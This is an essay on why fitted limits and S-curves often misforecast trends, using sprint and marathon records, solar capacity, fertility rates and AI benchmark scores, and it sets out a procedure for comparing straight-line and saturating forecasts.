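Runners have beaten four of these eight limits, all of which underestimated how fast people could run. That the other four still stand is only modest evidence for them, because this test can only rule out limits that are too slow. A limit of 9.00 seconds would also still stand. Einmahl and He also already knew Bolt's time of 9.58 when they made their estimate.

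Bolt matters as much here as he did for the straight line. The next-fastest men, Tyson Gay and Yohan Blake, both ran 9.69 seconds, so without Bolt the limit of 9.67 would be unbroken. Il Post's *L'uomo più veloce al mondo* (2026), published for his 40th birthday in August 2026, noted that his record had held since 2009. World Athletics' *Lyles runs world-leading 9.79 at US Championships* gives 9.79 as the fastest time of the year by July 2026. The idea that men's sprinting was close to a plateau has therefore held up better than the specific limit of 9.67.

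Forecasts with dates are easier to judge, because the event can come earlier or later than predicted. Mail & Guardian's *Why Usain Bolt strides ahead* (2009) describes a model that had tracked the 100-metre record well for about a century and predicted that nobody would run 9.69 until 2030. Bolt ran it 22 years early. Tatem and colleagues' straight line for Olympic winning times reached 9.69 in 2012, which was closer.

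The two-hour marathon gives a similar comparison with the opposite result. Sports Performance Bulletin's *What are the absolute limits to human performance levels?* mentions linear forecasts that put the first one in 2004. A data scientist at Monash University instead used a model in which gains become harder over time, and around 2019 estimated May 2032, as he recounts in Monash Lens' *Kenya's Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*. Sawe's run in April 2026 came 22 years after the linear date and six years before the saturating one. The line overshot and the curve undershot, but the curve was much closer. (The Monash date assumed a one-in-ten chance on a given day, so an early result was less surprising than the six years suggest.)

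The Monash model's limit has also moved each time the author updated it:

| Records included up to | Marathon record | Estimated limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2:01:39 | 1:58:05 | 3:34 |
| 2023 | 2:00:35 | 1:55:40 | 4:55 |
| 2026 | 1:59:30 | 1:54:00 | 5:30 |

The record fell by just over two minutes and the limit by just over four. By this estimate, runners are further from the limit now than they were in 2018. The author adjusted the odds behind the estimate in 2023, so the first two rows aren't strictly comparable, but the limit also fell by more than the record did between 2023 and 2026. He warns that new records have a significant effect on the forecast. A curve whose estimated limit keeps falling as records improve can still describe how progress slows, but it gives little indication of where progress will stop.

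The best-known forecast from 2008, that half of all records will be practically at their limits by 2027, has yet to be settled. Jamaica Observer (2012) reported that Berthelot was still repeating it after Bolt's records. The men's 100 metres now seems to have stopped improving. The men's pole vault seemed to have stopped too in 2007, when the outdoor record of 6.14 metres was 13 years old, but Mondo Duplantis has since raised the world record to 6.31 metres, an increase of 2.8%. Counting the records at their limits in 2027 would require the limit for each event, and even then the count could hardly contradict the forecast, because its interval runs from 2002, six years before publication, to 2120.

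### Limits under present conditions

Most of these researchers said that their limits assume unchanged conditions. *Records in athletics through extreme-value theory* (2006), an earlier study by Einmahl and Jan Magnus, defines its ultimate records as what is possible with today's knowledge, shoes, suits, equipment and drug laws. Berthelot and colleagues qualify their forecast for 2027 with the phrase "present conditions prevailing". This qualification matters because changes in conditions have often shifted results by more than the margins that the curves leave.

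Swimming shows how quickly a change in equipment can make a fitted limit wrong. The Paris data end in 2007, and polyurethane swimsuits arrived in 2008. Swimmers in high-tech suits broke 25 world records at the Beijing Games, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. The 2015 review puts the total gain from three generations of suits at about 3%, three times the average improvement that supposedly remained before the limits. The swimming federation banned the suits in 2010, and by the end of that year times had worsened by 1.8% for men and 1.4% for women. A limit fitted in 2007 could therefore be too slow for the swimmers of 2009, while the ban could make a limit fitted in 2009 too fast.

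In the marathon, shoes and nutrition have changed. Nevill and Whyte fitted their curves more than a decade before elite runners began racing in thick-soled shoes with carbon-fibre plates. The Monash model allows for new technology, but only if it arrives at a steady rate. Its author lists shoes and race-day fuelling among the things that had to go right for Sawe, along with good weather and a rival who stayed with him until the last few hundred metres.

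A curve fitted to sports records can give a limit that is too fast if athletes set some of those records with drugs that testers now detect. In 1993 Chinese women produced a third of the year's best performances in the data that the 2015 review covers, and five of them beat the 3,000-metre world record at a single competition. According to the review, nobody has come near the record set there since. Berthelot and colleagues had similar doubts about the women's 100 metres, and in 2008 they calculated its limit both with and without Griffith Joyner's record.

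The athletes also change. Fourteen nations competed at the 1896 Olympics and 202 in 2004. Marck and colleagues explain that a larger population contains more people with extremely rare bodies, and give Bolt as an example. African runners have come to dominate the marathon. According to the 2015 review, this source of progress will run out once sport has found and trained the best candidates everywhere. That is a reasonable argument for an eventual limit, but the date depends on how many potential champions have never had the chance to compete, and past records contain no information about them.

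## How to test a straight line against a saturating curve

Many of the limits that researchers fitted to sports records failed because shoes, swimsuits or the athletes themselves changed. Even without such changes, results from before the bend in an S-curve contain very little information about its ceiling.

### Why early results cannot fix the ceiling

The logistic curve y = e^t/(1 + e^t/L) starts near 1, grows at a rate of 1 and has a ceiling of L. The table gives its values for two ceilings, next to those of the pure exponential e^t, which has no ceiling.

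| t | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 35.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
| 6 | 80.1 | 287.5 | 403.4 |

The two curves' ceilings differ tenfold, but at t = 2 their values differ by only about 6%, so a forecaster whose measurements are off by 10% couldn't tell them apart. By t = 6 one curve is at 80 and the other at 287.

Telling the two curves apart is harder in practice, because forecasters also have to estimate the starting value and the growth rate. If the curve with the higher ceiling starts 0.3% lower and grows at a rate of 0.973 instead of 1, the two curves stay within 0.7% of each other from t = 0 to t = 2. At t = 6, the curve with the lower ceiling is at 80 and the other is still at 255.

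Far below its ceiling L, the logistic curve L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) is approximately L·e^(−km)·e^(kt). Early results determine the growth rate k and the product L·e^(−km), but every pair of ceiling L and inflection point m with the same product fits about equally well. Doubling the ceiling leaves the product unchanged if the inflection point moves 0.69/k years later, and a tenfold higher ceiling needs a delay of 2.3/k years. If k is 1 per year, a ceiling of 100 with progress starting to slow in five years can therefore fit the early data about as well as a ceiling of 1,000 with progress starting to slow in a little over seven years.

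Researchers who fit growth curves in biology often have this problem. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) tests a logistic model on 22 simulated early observations, which are enough to estimate the growth rate but not the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling even with observations up to the middle of the curve.

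All of this assumes that the true curve is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and writes growth as y′ = k·H(y)·y, where H is a braking term that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches its ceiling, L. For a logistic curve, H is 1 − y/L, so the braking starts immediately and three exact measurements would be enough to find the ceiling. But if H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), the curve is purely exponential up to L/2, and even infinitely many exact measurements below that point would fit every ceiling above L equally well.

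Sandberg and colleagues give the adoption of a new technology as a realistic example. Early sales come only from the first buyers, who may differ from later ones. A logistic curve fitted to those sales will still produce a ceiling, perhaps with a narrow interval, but the precision comes from the choice of formula. They call this "spurious certainty".

### How wrong fitted ceilings tend to be

To measure the error, Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1. They took five points before the inflection point, the last at 27% of the ceiling, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then estimated the ceiling from these points and repeated the process 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average was 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19,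 so knowing the growth rate removed most of the bias but did not reduce the spread.

These errors look modest partly because the set-up favoured the method. The fit allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value, so its estimates would have averaged 1.0 even if the data had contained no information about the ceiling. Three of the five points were also smaller than the noise. Sandberg and colleagues warn that any single trial is far more uncertain than one would guess from the averages.

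In a more revealing test, they simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve as each day's cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of the forecast, so every early fit implied that growth was about to slow. This error also tends to put early estimates of the ceiling near twice the current level, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. They recommend treating an early estimate as a lower bound on the ceiling, provided there is reason to think that the brake strengthens at least in proportion to y. If the brake is strong early and then weakens, the estimate may be too high.

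The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis reached a similar view from practice. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he estimates that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to historical data and reports that fitting programs are generally biased towards a low ceiling. He compensates by fitting several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. This remedy is rough, and his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years.

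The usual rule for how much of the curve a forecaster must see comes from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, a 1994 study by Modis and Alain Debecker based on some 35,000 simulated fits. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. (Modis's later article gives 95%.) The simulated data were logistic, so the rule leaves out the risk of choosing the wrong kind of curve. It is also circular, because a forecaster must know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half of the curve.

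Epidemics provide real examples because they end soon enough for forecasts to be checked. For the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* finds that the estimated final size settles only once the data extend slightly past the turning point. For SARS in Toronto in 2003, *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reports that each turning point could be detected five to ten days after it happened.

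Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spanish COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past well, but its 95% interval for the future ranged from a flattening epidemic to exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak, and the peak came around 18 April. This doesn't show that the 26% was a bad forecast, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, one day after the data ended. The range of possible futures stayed wide even when Castro and colleagues used simulated data with no noise, so better measurement alone would not have solved the problem.

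### Known ceilings and estimated ceilings

The problems so far come from having to estimate the ceiling. A benchmark scored from 0 to 100% has a known maximum score, which changes the comparison with a straight line.

A straight line has two parameters, and so does a logistic curve whose ceiling is fixed at 100%, so the common objection that an S-curve fits better only because it is more flexible doesn't apply. If the ceiling has to be estimated too, it becomes a third parameter, which early results barely constrain.

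A small example shows how much that parameter matters. Suppose a benchmark score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a rate of 1 per year, and five models released at half-year intervals score 4.7, 7.6, 11.9, 18.2 and 26.9%. The table shows four two-parameter curves fitted to these scores by least squares in percentage points.

| Curve | Largest miss on the five scores | Forecast three years after the last score |
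|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling fixed at 100% | 0.0 points | 88% |
| Logistic, ceiling fixed at 60% | 0.3 points | 58% |
| Exponential | 0.4 points | About 330% |
| Straight line | 2.0 points | 58% |

On a test with 500 tasks, the standard error of these scores ranges from about 1 point for the lowest to 2 points for the highest. The first three curves all miss the scores by far less than that, and even the straight line is hard to rule out. If the ceiling were fitted to the data, noise in the five scores would determine whether it came out at 60%, 100% or something else, and the forecast would move by 30 points. The exponential forecast can be ruled out because the scale ends at 100%, but ruling out a ceiling of 60% requires a reason to believe that models can eventually solve nearly all of the tasks.

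A fixed ceiling is only as reliable as the reason for choosing it. If some tasks are faulty, the practical ceiling may be 90% rather than 100%. This matters little for a score of 20% but a lot for one of 85%, where it is worth fitting the curve with both ceilings to see how far the forecast moves.

### A procedure for the comparison

These steps compare a straight line and a saturating curve on equal terms. Each step guards against a particular way of biasing the comparison toward a preferred answer.

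1. Choose the scale and the ceiling before fitting. Someone who tries percentage points, log-odds and several ceilings can find a combination to support almost any expectation. The ceiling should come from the scoring rules or from an audit of the tasks, and not from the scores that the curve has to explain.

2. Fit all candidates to the same results, with the same error measure. The difference between 98% and 99% is one point, as is the difference between 50% and 51%, but in log-odds the first is about 18 times as large. A curve fitted in log-odds will therefore work hardest at the extremes, and a line fitted in points won't, so the better fit may just reflect the choice of measure. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) concedes this kind of mismatch, noting that its S-curve and the exponential beside it optimise different loss functions.

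3. Use information criteria only to judge the fit within the data. With n results, p parameters and a sum of squared errors R, AIC is n·ln(R/n) + 2p, and BIC replaces 2p with p·ln(n). Lower is better. With 20 results, a third parameter has to cut the squared errors by about 10% to improve AIC and by about 14% to improve BIC. Neither criterion tests the forecast, because curves that differ greatly in the future can be almost identical in the past. Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known curves in 1998 and, as Sandberg and colleagues quote them, found that measures of fit alone "give inadequate guidance" for picking the right one.

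4. Backtest from several past dates, at the horizon that matters. If the question is next year's score, fit the curves to the results available at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and each time forecast one year ahead. A single starting date can be lucky. The horizon matters too, because a line may win at six months and lose at three years. Forecasts from neighbouring dates share most of their data, so five of them are worth less than five independent tests.

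5. Include a no-change forecast. Otherwise the winner may be only the better of two bad forecasts. The straight lines through Olympic sprint times explained most of the past variation and still lost to no change on average.

6. Score the stated intervals as well as the central values. For a 90% interval, a standard score takes the width of the interval and adds 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower is again better. If the result is 85%, an interval of 60–80% scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120, one of 40–95% scores 55, and one of 0–100% scores 100. Overconfident forecasters pay for their misses, and forecasters with intervals so wide that they can't fail pay for the width.

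7. If the data don't separate the candidates, average them. Picking one would throw away real uncertainty. A common rule gives each curve a weight proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the amount by which its AIC exceeds the best one. A curve that is 2 points worse than its only rival then gets a weight of 27%, which is too much to ignore. The average should be of the whole range of forecasts, not just the central values. If one curve predicts 58% and the other 88%, a single forecast of 73% describes an outcome that neither of them expects.

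Backtesting cannot detect a slowdown that has not started, whichever past dates are used. If the series has not bent yet, every past date lies on the steep part of the curve, so a forecast of continued growth will win every test, even if growth is about to slow. Finished series of the same kind, such as older benchmarks whose scores have already reached the top, can help because their later results show what happens after the bend. Where no such series exists, the only way to anticipate a bend is to understand the process behind the series.

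### Solar power

Solar power is the standard example of forecasters predicting a levelling-off too early. The forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year.

The main scenario in the IEA's 2012 *Outlook* had the world's solar capacity rising from 67 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2011 to just over 600 GW by 2035, according to Energy Matters' *Solar PV To Grow 26-Fold By 2035 (Maybe More)*. The world passed 600 GW by 2020. IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026*, from a research programme linked to the agency, puts the total at 2,960 GW at the end of 2025, with about 690 GW added that year, more than the total capacity the scenario had expected for 2035.

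Continuing the exponential trend would have overestimated solar capacity. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* gives average growth of 38% a year between 1998 and 2010. If capacity had kept growing at that rate from 2011, it would have reached about 6,100 GW by the end of 2025, roughly twice the real figure, because actual growth slowed to an average of 31% a year. A steady path to the IEA's 600 GW passes through about 380 GW in 2025, roughly an eighth of the real figure. The exponential forecast was much closer in proportional terms.

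The agency did not learn much from its misses. According to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Greenpeace's journalism site Unearthed, the agency's outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1–5 GW of solar capacity in 2015, and it added 50 GW. Carbon Brief points out that Greenpeace's own projections were also too low. In 2018 the IEA's main scenario still had yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By contrast, pv magazine reports that an LUT University review of all editions from 1993 to 2022 found the outlooks' projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

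The IEA replies that these scenarios are not forecasts, because they show what would happen if governments kept to their present policies. That is a fair point about any single edition, and policies did become more generous. But Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* finds the scenarios hard to believe even assuming unchanged policies. The price of solar panels has fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production, so decades of steady installation should make panels much cheaper and increase sales. Koomey also asks why growth driven by policy would stop at once if the policies continued. The IEA's reply doesn't apply to its separate five-year forecasts. Carbon Brief found in 2016 that these consistently showed growth in renewable energy dropping in the first year and then holding steady at a lower rate, while actual growth had increased every year for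 a decade.

Many of the IEA's projections were closer to straight lines than to S-curves, although people often tell this story as one of S-curves against exponentials. If yearly additions stay constant, total capacity rises in a straight line. A linear forecast of total capacity undershot badly because the true curve was still steepening. The 2018 scenario, a saturating curve with falling yearly additions, did even worse.

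Solar additions may now have reached the bend in the curve. They grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA now expects them to fall by 14% in 2026, from 634 GW to 547 GW. Estimates for 2025 vary with the method of counting. The IEA says this would be the first fall in over a decade, but Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) dates the previous one to 2018. The IEA expects additions of 632 GW in 2030, about the same as in 2025.

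This downturn was also hard to predict. In August the research company BloombergNEF still forecast 649 GW for 2026, but by November it had cut that to 556 GW. The main cause, according to Øvrebø, is a reform that forces Chinese solar producers to sell on the open market at much lower prices. A curve fitted to past capacity could not have accounted for that reform. According to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, the 2025 *World Energy Outlook* has a scenario with about 540 GW a year until 2035, which is very close to BloombergNEF's new estimate for 2026. This match is weak evidence for the IEA's method, because an agency that predicts a levelling-off every year will eventually be right.

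### Birth rates

Falling birth rates are a less one-sided example. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the United Nations repeatedly forecast that declines would flatten out, but the rates kept dropping. South Korea is one of the clearest cases. By 2022 its population was following the UN's most negative projections, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Demographic Trends Continue to Decline* (2022).

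South Korea's own statistical office has since made forecasts that were too high and too low. The figures below are fertility rates, the number of children a woman is expected to have. The two forecasts are from The Japan Times (2023), and the actual rates are from Jihoon Lee's February 2026 report for Reuters.

| | Lowest rate | Year of the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast made in 2021 | 0.70 | 2024 |
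| Forecast made in 2023 | 0.65 | 2025 |
| Actual, up to 2025 | 0.72 | 2023 |

The 2021 forecast of when the rate would start rising was nearly right, and if anything a year late. In 2023 the rate was still falling and the decline had outlasted expectations, so the office forecast a later rise and a lower minimum. The rate then rose to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025. The revised forecast for 2025 was too low by 0.15, and even the office's optimistic forecast for that year was only 0.75.

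The rebound may not last. KIHASA, a South Korean state research institute, says it is too early to conclude that a long-term increase has begun, and Lee attributes part of the rebound to a post-pandemic boost. But the case helps correct for the bias in collections of failed S-curves, which leave out the levelling-off forecasts that came true. Such a collection would also omit the men's 100 metres.

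### "As long again" as a default

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agrees that every exponential must end and that the best forecast comes from understanding the process behind it. For people who don't understand the process, he recommends assuming that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, a rule known as Lindy's law. He dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which gives it about seven more years, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

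His intuition comes from geysers. If a sign says a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because a visitor would have to arrive in the last hour of a 100,000-year wait. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, it is quite likely to erupt in the next hour.

The 22% comes from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a trend's life. A trend that has lasted a years then has a probability of a/(a + r) of lasting at least r more, because it will do so if at most that share of its life is over. For a = 7 and r = 2, the probability is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves 22% for an earlier end. The probability is one half when r = a, so "as long again" is the median remaining life. Alexander also calls it the average, but under this formula the average is infinite.

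The formula is much less precise than the slogan. For a seven-year-old trend, its 90% interval for the remaining time runs from about four months to 133 years, which would score very badly under step 6 above.

As a median, the rule has one advantage over announcing that the bend is here. If it is applied every year to a trend that lasts 28 years, it predicts an end that is too early in the first 14 years and too late in the last 14, so its errors balance. A forecaster who announces the end every year is too early 27 times. Solar power happens to fit this example. Counting from 1998, when Carbon Brief's growth figures begin, the rule applied in 2012 would have put the end in 2026. That fit is luck, because the rule would have given 2012 if applied in 2005, and 2042 if applied in 2020.

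It is also not obvious when a trend began. If the current AI trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it was a little over two years old in December 2026, and its chance of ending within two more years is nearly one half instead of 22%. The rule provides no way to choose between the two start dates.

The assumption that we arrive at a random moment is also doubtful. A tourist may come upon a geyser at a random moment, but people start to ask how long a trend will last when it becomes noticeable, which may be late in its life or just after it has sped up. Sandberg and colleagues discuss the physicist J. Richard Gott's version of the argument and advise caution in using it even to estimate the date of an inflection point.

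If nothing else is known about a trend, one guess is that it will last as long again as it already has. Another is that its ceiling is about twice the present value, which Sandberg and colleagues call a reasonable guess in that situation. For a quantity that has grown a hundredfold in seven years, the first guess allows another hundredfold increase, while the second allows only a doubling. For a logistic curve, the second guess also puts the inflection point at today's date. Both guesses assume the same ignorance, so choosing between them requires some other basis.

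Alexander's rule is therefore a reasonable answer to someone who claims, without giving a reason, that a trend is about to bend. It puts some burden of proof on that person, and the record of solar forecasts supports Alexander on this point. But the rule can't replace a known limit. If a benchmark score has risen from 0 to 80% in two years, the rule implies that the trend will continue for another two years, but at that pace of 40 points a year, the score would reach 100% in six months.

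## Forecasts of percentage scores on AI benchmarks

A straight-line forecast in percentage points must eventually fail on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, but forecasters still need to predict scores on particular dates. Several forecasts from 2025 can now be checked, and more of them undershot than overshot.

### From release dates to scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Each starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two predict the score directly, while the other four first forecast a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score.

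One of these measures is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The other is PC-1, the first principal component of many benchmark scores, which is the weighted average that best captures the differences between models.

With release date as the starting point, the two-step method works like this:

1. Take the models that set a new record when they came out, and fit a straight line to their ability: z = a + bt, where z is the ability measure and t is the release date.
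2. Fit an S-curve from ability to benchmark score, using all models: y = 1/(1 + e^(−(c + dz))). The ceiling is 100%.

Putting the first formula into the second gives log-odds of c + da + dbt, which is a straight line in time. So the two-step forecast is an ordinary logistic curve, like the direct forecast from release date. The two forecasts differ only in which data determine the slope, because the second step can be fitted to every model and not just the record-setters.

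Pimpale and colleagues backtested the six routes on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then forecast each group after the first by fitting each route to all the earlier groups. The table gives each route's typical error (the root-mean-square error, in percentage points) for record-setting models.

| Route to the score | From computing power | From release date |
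|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than computing power on both two-step routes. Other researchers have also had trouble forecasting from computing power. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only a minority of the formulas linking training scale to benchmark scores extrapolate reliably.

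These backtests can't show whether an S-curve beats a straight line, because all six routes end in an S-curve. Pimpale and colleagues did not test a straight line in percentage points or a no-change forecast. Few models set records, and some test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts that followed extended almost a year ahead.

For those forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo ratings, which are public for nearly all leading models. They chose three benchmarks for AI agents, meaning models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. These were SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, which has tasks from professional hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, which has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. RE-Bench uses a scale on which 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts, rather than a percentage. They set its ceiling at 1.67,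 their estimate of the best possible average.

An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore forecast two scores for January 2026, 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with the best available. For Cybench, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, they made only one forecast, 0.73, based on results from simple set-ups.

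### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

At about the same time, 421 people forecast the end-of-2025 scores on five benchmarks in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI graded their forecasts. The table compares both groups' forecasts with the best results, using the higher forecast where Pimpale and colleagues made two.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Pimpale and colleagues | Median survey answer | Best score, end of 2025 |
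|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

(The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are those of OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems.)

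The curve and the survey both overshot on SWE-bench Verified, by 6 and 7 points, and both undershot on Cybench, by 16 and 20 points. On RE-Bench the curve was far too low and the survey was nearly right. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative, because they fitted it mostly to models from before o1, the OpenAI model that began the practice of using much more computing power to reason before answering.

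The survey's median beat a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks, usually by a wide margin. On OSWorld, the median missed by 13 points, while a no-change forecast would have missed by 48. The gap was smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by 7 points and a no-change forecast would have missed by 9.

The forecasters' median was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only trivially so on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. One might have expected them to overshoot, since most were early in their careers in AI and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI interprets the written answers on Cybench as showing that some forecasters judged the tasks to be hard without extrapolating the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

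SWE-bench Verified is an exception, because some people overshot by reasoning from the S-curve. They noted that the best score was already 72% and argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve. But a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is steepest at 50%. Its slope is 81% of the maximum at a score of 72% and only 42% at 88%, so a forecast that followed the curve would have shown progress in percentage points slowing down.

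*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, overshot on the same benchmark. According to the forum user tdko, it forecast 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

None of these overshoots lasted long. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, above all three forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues had expected 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, so their forecast was about a month early. A logistic curve through their two central forecasts, 87% in January and 90% in March, would not reach 93.9% until the summer, so the best score went from below their curve to above it within four months.

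A forecast that is off by several points near the top of the scale can thus be early or late by a few months. On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected a model to reach the human expert level around December 2026. A model did so about a year sooner. Their 95% interval included the right date, but it spanned almost eight years (August 2025 to May 2033), so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

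### Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checks a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of results. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and took part in LEAP, a forecasting panel. He finds that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated it, and they did so only slightly.

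Todd's own forecasts were higher than most and still missed badly on percentage scores:

| Benchmark | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |

He had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. These were the only two of his five formal forecasts where the outcome fell outside his stated interval.

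He gives two reasons. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The second point is nearly right in log-odds, where the first step is 0.71 and the second is 0.81. Going from 10% to 12% adds the same two percentage points as the first step but is a step of only 0.20. However, the doubling rule works only for low scores. Going from 40% to 80% is a step of 1.79, and a score of 60% cannot double. A forecaster who responded to Todd's mistake by assuming that scores keep doubling would soon overshoot.

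His scorecard is also somewhat tilted towards finding undershoots, because he published it in October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. A benchmark forecast is too low if models have already beaten it, but one they haven't reached could still come true, so it can't yet count as too high. Todd says, for example, that his own forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. This tilt can't explain misses as large as those in the table, where the forecasts were already too low a year before the deadline.

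The most extreme undershoot he reports was in a forecast of a date, not a percentage. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

### A line through the first FrontierMath Tier 4 scores

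When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in October 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems then in use, or 12.5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in the corrected version, or 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and describes the benchmark as having reached its ceiling.

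Suppose a forecaster had fitted curves to the first two scores and extended them to September 2026.

| Forecast from the first two scores | September 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.5% | 85 points too low |
| Straight line in percentage points | 40% | 58 points too low |
| Straight line in log-odds | 85% | 13 points too low |
| Exponential | 360% | Impossible |

The line in percentage points rises by 2.5 points a month and would not have reached 97.6% until August 2028. A tangent drawn near the bottom of an S-curve should undershoot, and here the undershoot was very large. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% was much closer but still too low.

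Two scores are very little data, and each of the 48 problems counts for about two percentage points. If the first model had solved two problems (4.2%), the log-odds line would have given 92% for September 2026. If it had solved three (6.3%), the line would have given 70%. The line in percentage points would have given 43% or 35%, far too low in both cases. The log-odds forecast was closer to the actual score, but the 13-point error in the table is partly due to luck.

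The scores are also harder to compare because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026. According to Tech Jack Solutions, it corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems, and the number in use fell from 48 to 41. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar. So some of the rise from 5% to 97.6% came from corrected answer keys.

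As a rough upper limit on this effect, if all 12 corrected problems and all seven removed ones had counted correct answers as wrong, even a perfect model could have been credited with solving only 29 of the original 48, or 60%. Rescaling the early scores to that ceiling raises them from 5% and 12.5% to about 8% and 21%. The straight line in percentage points then gives 66% for September 2026, and the log-odds line gives 93%. Both forecasts are still too low, and the straight line is still further off.

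### Letting the data choose the ceiling

A forum analyst fitted S-curves to the scores on four benchmarks, estimating each curve's ceiling from the data, and all four curves levelled off below 80%. One possible explanation was that more than 20% of the tasks were impossible to solve. The analyst thought that share was clearly too high and concluded instead that AI progress was slowing down.

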